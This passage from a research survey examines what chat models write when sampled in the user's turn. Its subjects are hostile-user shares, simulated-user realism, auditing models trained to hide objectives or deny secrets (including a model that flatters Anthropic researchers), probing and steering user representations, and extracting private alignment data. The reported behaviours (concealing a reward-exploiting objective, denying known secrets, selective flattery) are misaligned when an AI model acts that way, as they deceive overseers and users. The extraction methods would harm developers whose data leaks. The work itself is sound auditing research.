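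The conversations are also unusually short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had one or two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only one message, a greeting. *ThoughtTrace* finds that two-turn exchanges dominate both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, while its own conversations most often have six to eight turns. Length matters less when comparing first messages, but a longer conversation gives a hostile user more chances to reveal what they want.

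A fair comparison of imagined and real users would use only first messages and label both sets the same way. The subject labels could be the 24 types, such as computer programming and creative ideation, that Jeong and colleagues took from OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use and applied to LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. Applying them to the Llama 3 messages would show whether information-seeking is as dominant among real users, which we can't tell from the current labels.

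Comparing rates of hostile users would also require running the classifier on the same parts of each conversation. Xu and colleagues' figures include flags on the model's answers, so they aren't directly comparable with flags on WildChat's user messages.

### Why the share could be low

The simplest explanation is that the training data contained few hostile prompts. That is plausible for a mixture aimed mainly at useful skills, but confirming it would require checking Llama 3's training data.

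Another possibility is that the model is reluctant to write harmful text under any label. The coin-flip experiment supports this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the harmless task while the base model showed little preference. A chat model that avoids harmful requests even when a coin is supposed to decide might also avoid them when it writes a user's first message.

*Masking the user's words* could have the same effect. If the model were trained only on the answers, it would have to learn about hostile users from those answers. A reply such as "I can't help with that" contains almost nothing about the request, so masked training on refusals might teach the model how to refuse without teaching it what attackers ask. A longer refusal that names the danger would reveal more about the request.

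Finally, *a lenient classifier* could miss hostile messages, especially polite ones. Missing half of them would be enough to turn 0.4% into 0.2%.

These explanations can overlap, but training several copies of the same base model on different mixtures would separate them. Hostile prompts would make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the prompts in each mixture, with the rest unchanged. For each mixture, one copy would train on all tokens and another only on the answers. The researcher would sample user turns from every copy, give each copy preference training that rewards refusals, and then sample again. Control copies would get the same amount of preference training on harmless prompts. People would label a random selection of the user turns.

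| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few hostile prompts in training | The hostile share rises with the share in the mixture, whichever tokens the loss covers |
| Masked user tokens | The hostile share rises with the mixture when the loss covers all tokens, but hardly changes when it covers only answers |
| Reluctance | The hostile share falls after training on refusals but not in the control group |
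| Lenient classifier | People find many more hostile turns than the classifier does |

Part of this test has a precedent. In their study of defences, Huang and colleagues changed the share of women among imagined patients by rewarding the patients' text. The experiment proposed here would test whether rewarding only the assistant's replies also changes which users the model imagines.

For a model whose training data is private, XSTest offers an easier but weaker test. A researcher could compare the probabilities that the chat model and its base model assign to the unsafe and safe prompts, first after the user label and then after a neutral heading such as "Question from a forum:". If the unsafe prompts are less probable relative to the safe ones in the chat model than in the base model, even after the forum heading, the chat model is probably less inclined to write such text anywhere. If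 the drop appears only after the user label, the model has more likely learned something about its users.

### How closely imagined users resemble people

Even from correct shares, we would learn little about behaviour if the imagined users didn't write and act like people. The strongest evidence on whether they do comes from models instructed to play a user, not from models given only the bare template.

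*Flipping the Dialogue* compares such models with UserLM-8b, which Microsoft researchers trained to write as a user. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, and the model then learned to write the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. The training loss therefore covered the user's words, which ordinary fine-tuning masks.

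One measure of success is *perplexity*, which shows how surprising a model finds real text. For *N* tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Without a summary of the user's goal, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 5.6 on messages from WildChat users it hadn't trained on, compared with 26.2 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 98.3 for the base version. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the three models scored 14.9, 40.3 and 90.0.

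The chat version of Llama 3 predicts users' messages better than the base version does. Post-training may have taught it something about users, or the base version may have handled the chat format poorly. UserLM-8b's much lower scores (lower is better) show that the chat version still had a lot to learn about users.

The researchers also compared first messages on two scores. One measures how little vocabulary the messages share. The other is the average confidence of Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, that a person wrote the messages.

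| Writer of the first message | Variety of vocabulary | Confidence that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The detector almost never classified the chat models' messages as human, even though their prompts included instructions to imitate human habits such as occasional typos. This Llama model is the smaller of the two that Xu and colleagues sampled. Messages generated from its bare template might look more natural, because the model has no instruction to play a role. Running the same detector on the released collection would show whether they do.

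The choice of simulated user can change how good an assistant appears. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself, left out details and added new demands, which makes a user harder to help. A chat model's own imagined users may seldom behave that way.

UserLM could also help test the counting method. The researchers trained a version without summaries, which starts its first message from the user label alone. Its loss covered the users' words and its training data, WildChat, is public, so a researcher could sample it, count the subjects or hostile messages, and compare their shares with those in WildChat. If the shares didn't match even for this model, estimates from a chat model trained with the users' words masked from the loss would be hard to trust.

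Jeong and colleagues found similar problems in behaviour. They had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused student in mathematics lessons, then compared its messages with those of real students. They also tested the model while pushing its internal activity towards the user's role. The table gives the percentage of messages that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated | Simulated, with a strong push |
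|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The ordinary simulated student asks twice as many clarifying questions as a real one but hardly ever misunderstands. The push closes most of the gap in misunderstandings, but it also makes the student unrealistically doubtful and error-prone. It can also make different simulated students more alike. When Jeong and colleagues gave the model profiles of individual students, the strongest push most often produced the weakest expression of those profiles.

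Models are also poor at judging when people give up. GPT-5.4 identified the turn at which the user left in only 3.9% of 735 real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 10.7%.

These results suggest another possible reason for the shortage of hostile users. The direction that Jeong and colleagues associate with the user's role points only modestly away from traits such as cooperative, accommodating and rational. If an assistant's habits carry over into the messages it writes for users, those users will tend to be polite and reasonable. Rude users would then be too rare, as well as dangerous ones, and a count of rude but harmless messages could show this. The study focused on one fairly small model and used other models as judges, so this is a hypothesis to test on bare-template messages.

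More realistic wording may not be enough to make a simulated conversation pass for a real one. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used base models to write prompts that were harder to distinguish from WildChat messages. The researchers then gave the tool to Petri, an automated agent that tests models for bad behaviour through simulated conversations. Single prompts became more realistic, but the full conversations were no harder to tell from real ones. The researchers found that the conversations were still recognisable by their harmful scenarios and the unnatural way they unfolded.

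## Whether the sampled user matches what the model really assumes

Finding that 1% of a model's imagined users are hostile tells us about the text it writes under the user label, but not yet whether it answers real people as if 1% of them were hostile. A model assumes something about its users when its answers suit one kind of person even though the message doesn't say who is asking. For example, 18 mg of iron a day suits most women under 50, while 8 mg suits most men. A model that always recommends 18 mg to people who haven't given their age or sex is answering as if everyone were a woman under 50.

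Researchers can train a known assumption like this into a model and check whether it appears in the user's turn. They can also look for assumptions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### A secret about the user

Samuel Marks and his team introduced user-turn sampling as an auditing technique in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the team had trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four groups of investigators tried to find the objective, and three succeeded. They had several tools, so their success doesn't show how much the sampled user turns helped.

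*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* bases the technique on the idea that training a model to keep a secret mostly teaches the assistant not to reveal it, and that this restraint may not carry over when the model writes as the user.

The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned one version on 500 questions with answers that suited a woman, and another on answers that suited a man. In the published examples, the training data for both versions includes the same question about iron, but the answers recommend different amounts. The researchers used another 150 examples to train each version to deny knowing the user's gender.

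A smaller model then had to guess the gender. For the user-turn test, the researchers wrote a conversation in which the assistant said it couldn't guess the user's gender but was sure the user knew it. They started the user's next message with "For your information, I am:" and had the model finish it. The table compares this with other methods, all tested on questions that asked for the gender directly.

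| What the guesser saw besides the model's ordinary reply | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% |
| A reply written with noise added to the model's activations | 57.1% |
| A reply sampled at a high temperature | 59.8% |
| Words the model was considering at an intermediate step | 66.2% |
| Descriptions of concepts active inside the model | 87.0% |
| An assistant's reply that the researchers had started | 95.5% |
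| A user's message that the researchers had started | 97.7% |

These figures average the female and male versions. If both versions had always written "female", the guesser would have been right half the time, so 97.7% is strong evidence that the planted gender affected the user's turn. It probably did so through the answers, because the questions in the published examples are the same in both versions.

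Almost any model will finish "For your information, I am:" with some description, but an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't have a second version with the opposite gender for comparison. The test also used a temperature of 0, so a model that slightly favoured "female" would have looked certain.

Choosing effective wording also required knowing the secret. Ten similar openings for the assistant's reply, for example, had success rates from 44.6% to 88.0%, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which one to trust.

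User-turn sampling also recovered instructions hidden in a coded prompt, with an average similarity score of 96.8 out of 100, compared with 13.4 from ordinary replies. But when the secret was a single word that the model could only hint at, the method succeeded in just 7.2% of attempts, although no other method did better. The researchers explain that training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language worked better. So if a kind of user is missing from the samples, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't expect such users, because training may have suppressed the words they would use.

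### Users who say they work at Anthropic

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. These secrets are harder to guess because the investigating AI agent doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

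The basic sampling tool adds the user label after a system message and returns one message. In the more successful batch version, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 different contexts, each with a system message and sometimes a question and answer. The audited model then continues each context as the user.

The batch version succeeded 53.2% of the time, the second-best rate among the 13 sets of tools. A similar tool that had the model continue plain text, without a chat template, reached 58.0%. Starting the assistant's reply in varied contexts reached 51.6%. The user label may therefore matter less than the variety of the prompts.

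Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then undergone preference training that penalised confessions. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some failures happened because the agent didn't follow up relevant evidence, so the success rates may understate how often the imagined users provided clues.

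The clearest success involved a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools for reading activations didn't help. With the batch tool, the agent noticed imagined users who claimed to work at Anthropic, then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents describing the behaviour, and in 14 of 16 on a version trained on example conversations.

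The second version is especially relevant because the researchers masked the users' messages when they taught it the behaviour, yet its imagined users still mentioned Anthropic. With masking in Huang and colleagues' experiment, however, the share of women among imagined patients barely followed the share in the training data. The results may differ because the model had to detect who worked at Anthropic to predict the right answer, whereas a doctor's reply often doesn't depend on the patient's gender.

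If this is right, hostility may survive masking better than gender does, because it affects whether the assistant should refuse. But the Anthropic example can't show how well the *share* of such users survives. Giving the original Llama model the same contexts would show how often it invents Anthropic employees without special training.

A data error during the project shows the risk of reading too much into user turns. In the preference data for the first set of models, an average of 11.2% of the examples rewarded a user's message where an assistant's reply belonged. The worst-affected model then added an invented user message to 66.3% of its replies. After the researchers retrained that model on corrected data, the rate fell to 0.6%. The reported success rates come from the corrected models.

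### From planted assumptions to natural ones

These experiments show that a strong assumption can appear in the user's turn, even if the assistant denies having it. A commercial model's assumptions are likely to be harder to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* gave each model its secret in one short round of fine-tuning, and warns that secrets acquired over several stages of training may be more spread out inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity.

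The guesser in the gender test also knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options. Guessing correctly under those conditions is much easier than discovering an unknown assumption. The high success rate therefore shows that the method can work, but an auditor who finds no hidden assumptions in an ordinary model can't conclude that it has none.

A planted gender is also the same for every user, while the user prior is a distribution. We don't know whether a model trained to give 70% of people advice suited to women would imagine women 70% of the time. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same questions, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers suited to women, then checking whether the imagined users and the advice to new users both follow those percentages.

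### Reading the user from activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for four attributes in Llama 2 Chat 13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that add up a model's activations with a learned weight on each one. If *x* is the list of 5,120 activations at one token and θ is the list of weights, a probe for women gives the probability

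$$P(\text{woman}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

To train the probes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama write 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a specified type. To read a user's gender, they added "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of the conversation and took the activations at the last token. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

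The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because someone could often work out the attribute from the words alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of characters or words in the same conversations, without using Llama's activations. It was 92% to 98% accurate, about as good as the probes. Garg recommends measuring a probe against this baseline:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{baseline accuracy}}{1-\text{baseline accuracy}}$$

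A value of 0 means the probe adds nothing, and 1 means it closes the whole gap. Probes that tell whether a statement is true score high. After training on comparisons of numbers, they were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the text baseline was 49% accurate, so *U* is 0.94. For user attributes there is almost no gap to close, because the role-played users were supposed to reveal their attributes. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

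A test on real people provides stronger evidence. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, applied probes trained on role-played conversations to Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time without further training. A text classifier might also do well, since Garg's baseline still scored 76% to 90% on the four attributes when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's. Running that baseline on the Reddit comments would show whether it does.

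Probes can also fail on natural conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested probes trained on prompts that contained explicit clues about the user. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts across three models, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations.

Holmov and colleagues therefore trained their own method on natural conversations, using the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as the target. The method compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and checks whether a second copy of the model can give the same answers from those numbers, without seeing the conversation. This measures what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong.

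### Changing the answers

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender bias, put men's and women's names at the end of prompts. Probes could identify the name's gender with up to 71.7% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), but the names had no effect on the model's answers, although the writing style did affect them.

*Steering* is a more direct test. The researcher adds a direction *v* to the activations while the model writes its answer:

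$$x' = x + N v$$

*N* sets the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues used probe weights as directions and asked 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question they generated two answers, one pushed towards each end of the attribute, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which user, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

The reading probes used the added sentence about the user, while the control probes used the activations at the end of the user's last message. The control probes were slightly less accurate but better at changing the model's answers.

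| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Some of the changes were troubling. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model normally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

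Strong enough steering might change answers in ways that never happen in ordinary use, so the follow-up compared steering with telling the model about the user. Across 120 requests, the two had the same kind of effect. Gradually increasing the user's apparent status also raised the prices of the items the model suggested, as we would expect if the model used this information in its answers.

Other researchers have looked beyond demographics. Transluce, an AI research lab, trained decoders that read what a model assumes about the user from its activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that the decoders work better than asking the model directly, and that they predict how the model's behaviour changes when researchers edit the activations. Among other concerns, they worry that a model might infer that someone is paranoid and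 then reinforce the person's unfounded fears.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied assumptions that nobody had planted. They asked models to describe what the writer of a message wanted, then trained probes to predict the answers. For questions about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". Steering Llama models towards assumptions of this kind made them validate people more, and steering away made them validate people less.

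However, the name of a direction can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues expected steering towards a user who wants objectivity to make the answers more direct, but it made the models hedge more.

The most relevant result for hostile users comes from Holmov and colleagues, who found that changing the intent a model attributes to the user changes whether it refuses, even when the request stays the same. However, in Llama 3.1 8B, their edits changed 78% of answers about the targeted attribute but also 37% of answers about other attributes. Some effects on refusal could therefore come from an unintended change in, say, the user's apparent age.

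### The present user and the expected user

The probes and steering experiments concern the person now speaking, not the user prior. The difference is visible in Chen and colleagues' dashboard, which displays the probes' readings next to the chat. At the start, every attribute is "unknown" because the conversation doesn't contain enough information yet.

The probes' readings can also change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a blog post about Llama 3.2 3B, describes conversations in which a user of a different age takes over. The readings switched immediately if the text announced the change, and otherwise usually after about one turn. A reading of "child" in such a conversation is evidence about the latest messages, but very little evidence about how many children the model expects.

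Cheng and colleagues' results come closer to a general expectation, because the models assumed a need for validation across many different messages. People seem to want reassurance less often from AI than from other people. The researchers showed participants questions worded to hint at a wish for reassurance. Participants chose emotional support or reassurance as the main aim 94% of the time when they thought of the questions as addressed to another person, and 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned the assumption from conversations between people.

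But assuming which messages will arrive is different from assuming what they mean. The users Llama 3 imagines mostly ask for information, yet the model could still treat nearly every question about a quarrel as a plea for reassurance.

The two kinds of assumption can be compared using a basic rule of probability. If *x* stands for a possible first message, a consistent reasoner's expected share of women is

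$$P(\text{woman})=\sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{woman}\mid x)$$

To estimate the right-hand side, a researcher could sample 2,000 first messages from the bare template. The researcher would then start a new conversation with each message, as if a person had sent it, and record the probability the model gives to its author being a woman. The average of these probabilities is the estimate. This method uses the whole sample, including the majority of messages that human labellers would mark undecidable.

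The researcher could compare this average with the model's inference from a message that reveals almost nothing, such as "Hi". If men and women are equally likely to open with "Hi", a consistent model should give about the same probability in both cases. If the average is 65% but the model infers 40% from the greeting, the imagined users are a poor guide to how the model treats a real person whose gender is unclear.

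### Whether expected hostility changes refusals

Suppose 20% of hostile users and 1% of harmless users ask how to open a locked car. If 100 of 10,000 users are hostile, 20 hostile users and 99 harmless ones will ask, so someone who asks has a 17% chance of being hostile. If 1,000 are hostile, 200 hostile users and 90 harmless ones will ask, and the chance rises to 69%.

In general, if hostile users make up a share *h* of all users and are *L* times as likely as harmless users to send a request, then

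$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{request})=\frac{L\,h}{L\,h+(1-h)}$$

The next table shows the result for three requests. The first is equally likely to come from either kind of user, the second is the question about the car, and the third almost never comes from a harmless user.

| Times likelier from a hostile user | 1% of users hostile | 5% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
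| 20 | 17% | 51% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

If a model refuses whenever it judges the user more likely than not to be hostile, it would answer the question about the car if it expected 1% of users to be hostile, but refuse if it expected 5% or 10%. Its response to each of the other two requests would be the same at all three rates. Any effect of the user prior on refusals should therefore be largest for ambiguous requests.

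Refusals alone can't reveal the prior, because they also depend on how bad each mistake is. Let *c* be the cost of helping a hostile user and *b* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

$$L\,\frac{h}{1-h}>\frac{b}{c}$$

If helping a hostile user is nine times as bad as refusing an honest one, a careful model should refuse once the chance of hostility passes 10%. It would refuse to explain how to open the car even if it expected only 1% of all users to be hostile. An outsider who saw the refusal couldn't tell whether the model expected many attackers or was very cautious about a few.

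Chat models may not use these quantities at all. Post-training directly rewards refusing certain requests, so a model could learn which requests to refuse without estimating how common hostile users are. Its refusals also need not be consistent with the messages it would write as a user.

None of the experiments above compares what share of a model's imagined users are hostile with how often the model refuses ambiguous requests. Holmov and colleagues come closest, but they changed the inferred intent of one user at a time, not the share of hostile users the model expects.

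A quick comparison could use the user messages that Xu and colleagues released from several model families. A researcher would estimate the share of hostile messages for each model and count how many of the safe but alarming questions in XSTest it refuses. The result could easily mislead, because a model that avoids harmful text under any label would both write few hostile users and refuse often. Models that write fewer hostile users might then refuse more, the opposite of what the calculation predicts, even if their expectations about users had no effect on refusals.

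A better experiment would change the imagined users without teaching the model anything about refusing. The researcher would train copies of one chat model on users' first messages, with the loss on the user's words and no assistant replies in the data. Hostile messages would make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set, and the rest would be ordinary. The researcher should train several copies at each percentage, since training runs on the same data can give different results.

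After training, people would label a random sample of each copy's imagined users to confirm that the hostile share had changed. Every copy would then answer the same 500 ambiguous requests, along with some clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones. The researcher would count refusals and use multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each user being hostile. If the model reasons consistently, the odds it assigns to a user being hostile should be 11 times as high after training on the 10% mixture as after training on the 1% mixture.

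| Result as the hostile share rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Inferred hostility and refusals of ambiguous requests both rise | The user prior affects conduct |
| Inferred hostility rises, but refusals don't | The model mostly refuses by type of request |
| Imagined users change, but inferred hostility and refusals don't | The model uses separate information to write users and to judge them |
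| Refusals of clearly harmless requests rise just as much | Reading hostile messages made the model more cautious in general |

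## Recovering private alignment data from sampled user turns

Some of the questions a chat model writes for its imagined users may be copied from its training data. If so, anyone who downloads an open-weight model could collect prompts that its developer paid for and kept private. Xu and colleagues left open whether the messages they sampled from Llama 3 included such copies. In October 2025, Barbero and colleagues concluded that open models reproduce a large amount of their alignment data.

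Some of the researchers' examples are almost certainly copied from training data. It is much less certain how common copying is, because they didn't measure how close a model's questions come to similar data it hasn't trained on.

### Searching for the closest match

Barbero and colleagues hypothesized that the bare chat template would bring out post-training data because its special tokens first appear at that stage. They sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B at a temperature of 1 and compared them with the 939,344 question-answer pairs in its supervised fine-tuning set. In the published examples, the model usually writes both a question and an answer.

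To compare the texts, the researchers used embeddings from a Google model, gemini-embedding-001. If *g* is a generated text, *d<sub>i</sub>* is training example *i* and *e* stands for the embedding, the sample's score is

$$\text{score}(g)=\max_i\; e(g)\cdot e(d_i)$$

The dot product is 1 for identical embeddings and lower for texts that differ in meaning. A sample's score is its highest dot product with any training example. The researchers count a sample as memorised if it scores above 0.95. They call this approximate *semantic memorisation*, because the model reproduces the meaning and structure of a training example but not necessarily its exact words.

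### Same question, different characters

Most earlier research compared characters instead. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by length gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Google's Gemini 2.5 developers count a text as approximately memorised if its similarity score is above 0.9. When Barbero and colleagues applied that rule to 100,000 samples from OLMo 2, the memorisation rate seemed negligible.

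The rule misses their main example, a multiple-choice question the model wrote about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The closest training example has the same question and the same answer, option E, 5184, but the model changed the four wrong options and some of the words around the solution. The embedding score was 0.986, while the string similarity was only 0.699, which means that turning one text into the other would take changes amounting to about 30% of the longer text.

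Both solutions also make the same mistake of writing 12³ × 6⁴ as "(12)3 x 64", with the exponents as ordinary digits. A model inventing a new problem would be unlikely to do this, so the shared mistake is better evidence of copying than either score. It doesn't show which stage of training the copied text came from.

A difference in length can also lower string similarity. In another example, the model repeated a question about simple interest on a loan almost word for word but gave only the answer, while the training example also has five options and a worked solution. The string similarity was 0.43 and the embedding score was 0.97.

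Barbero and colleagues conclude that string matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten. Their examples show that it misses some real copies. But the factor of ten holds only if most of the extra samples that embeddings pick out are also copies, and they don't report having people label a random selection to check. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they make the stronger claim that "models leak at least ten times more training data than previously believed". The experiment's result is narrower, because it compares two ways of measuring the same model's output.

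### What a score of 0.95 looks like

The paper's appendices print pairs of texts at different scores. The table summarises eight of them.

| Score | What the model wrote | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of saris after two discounts, with a wrong answer | The same question with the right answer |
| 0.97 | Instructions for rounding numbers to powers of 2, then four numbers | Similar instructions, then nine other numbers |
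| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister |
| 0.95 | A run of linear equations in odd layouts, such as "Solve this plz." | The same layouts with different equations |
| 0.94 | A pizza with 16 slices, of which 4 are left | A pizza with 24 slices, of which 8 are left |
| 0.90 | The cost of renting a car for a week, with a mileage fee | The cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
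| 0.85 | The number of days a professor's class has for a project | The hours a professor needs to review students' projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send in the Clowns" |

The scale is compressed, so a score that seems high may mean only that both texts are school mathematics. Two problems that share little besides a professor and some projects still score 0.85.

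The cutoff also separates pairs that seem to be the same kind of match. The problem about Emily's height counts as memorised and the one about the pizza doesn't, though in both the model has put new people and numbers into a familiar exercise. Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 by hand after looking at examples. They consider it conservative and acknowledge that a different threshold would give a different rate, a weakness that string matching shares.

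The linear equations are the hardest case to call memorisation, because none of the equations the model wrote appears in the matching example. The model reproduced a set of layouts and a type of exercise, which could matter a great deal to a developer who wanted to keep them secret. But a program that filled the same layouts with random numbers might also pass the threshold without having memorised anything.

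A high score doesn't mean the answer is right, either. Taking 10% and then 5% off 400 rupees leaves 342. The model chose 338 and showed a calculation that ended in 324, but the text still scored 0.98.

### How much of the training set comes back

Barbero and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to measure how much of the training set the samples reveal. For each training example, they recorded the best score among the million samples, which they call *coverage*. They needed this second measure because the memorisation rate is only the share of samples that match a training example, so a model that wrote one training question a million times would have a rate of 100% while revealing a single example.

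Coverage was very uneven and favoured examples with many versions or close matches in earlier training data. More sampling can only increase coverage, but the rare examples will probably appear last.

Other examples in the training set can also affect how well a model memorizes a particular one. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on emails containing invented codes. Codes that appeared only twice were detectable when the training set also contained codes repeated up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, the signal fell to chance. The total number of codes the model saw also differed between the two runs, so the cause isn't clear. Still, a rate measured on one fine-tuning set may not apply to another.

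The chat template contributes less than the hypothesis might suggest. Adding the user label raised the average best score only from 0.857 to 0.892. On the table's scale, that is a move from roughly the level of the two professors to that of the two rental cars. Both averages are well below the threshold, so they don't suggest that the typical sample is an exact copy, though a small group of samples could be.

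An almost empty prompt may be enough to make a model reproduce training text, whatever label the prompt contains. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a model called Comma reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training data in 17.7% of the texts it wrote with no prompt, compared with 0.9% of those it wrote from generic prompts.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

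Reinforcement learning seems unlikely to make a model reproduce its training data, because it rewards only the answer. Barbero and colleagues tested this on Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a version of Qwen2.5 that learned to reason from a public set of problems. Its template is a paragraph of ordinary text about a user who asks a question and an assistant who thinks before answering, and it ends with "This is the problem:".

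From that opening, the researchers drew 100,000 samples. The model very consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer. Some questions matched the training set exactly, including one that asks for the quotient of

$$\frac{3z^4-4z^3+5z^2-11z+2}{2+3z}$$

Coincidence is unlikely to explain why five coefficients appear in the right order and the divisor is written with its constant first, as 2 + 3*z*. The model generated the reasoning itself, since the training set contains only questions and final answers.

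The researchers also compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more likely, and the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. With that increase, seeing a given question once would typically take about 100,000 samples instead of about 100 billion.

Unlike the OLMo experiment, this comparison includes a model from before the training. But reinforcement learning could have made all mathematics questions more likely after that opening, including questions the model never practised on. The researchers would also need to measure the change on similar questions outside the training set.

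*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of control for a related problem, in which a model memorises false statements it made up during reinforcement learning. The researchers also collect false statements from the model's answers to held-out questions, for which it never receives a reward. They measure how much training contributed by taking the difference in memorisation scores between the two sets.

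Earlier research gives some reason for caution. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation because companies may use real users' data for alignment. Barbero and colleagues cite the paper as showing that models memorise less from reinforcement learning than from instruction tuning with the same amount of computing.

How could training on answers make a question more likely? Barbero and colleagues offer an explanation that they describe as speculation. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the answer, θ the model's weights before one small training step and θ′ the weights after it. If η is the size of the step, then

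$$\log P(Q;\theta')\approx\log P(Q;\theta)+\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log P(A\mid Q;\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log P(Q;\theta)$$

Each gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability fastest. If the two gradients point partly the same way, their dot product is positive, and training the model to write the answer also makes it more likely to write the question. Some overlap is plausible for worked solutions, since they often repeat the polynomial from the question, but the researchers didn't measure it.

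The model may also have learned the question earlier in training, when its words still counted towards the loss. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes it as well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. Post-training could therefore make a question easier to extract even if the model had already learned it.

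### Training a new model on the samples

A competitor may not care whether each question is an exact copy if the collection is useful. Barbero and colleagues tested how useful it is in the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, where they fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on either the original or the extracted data. The table gives the full scores as percentages.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
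| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

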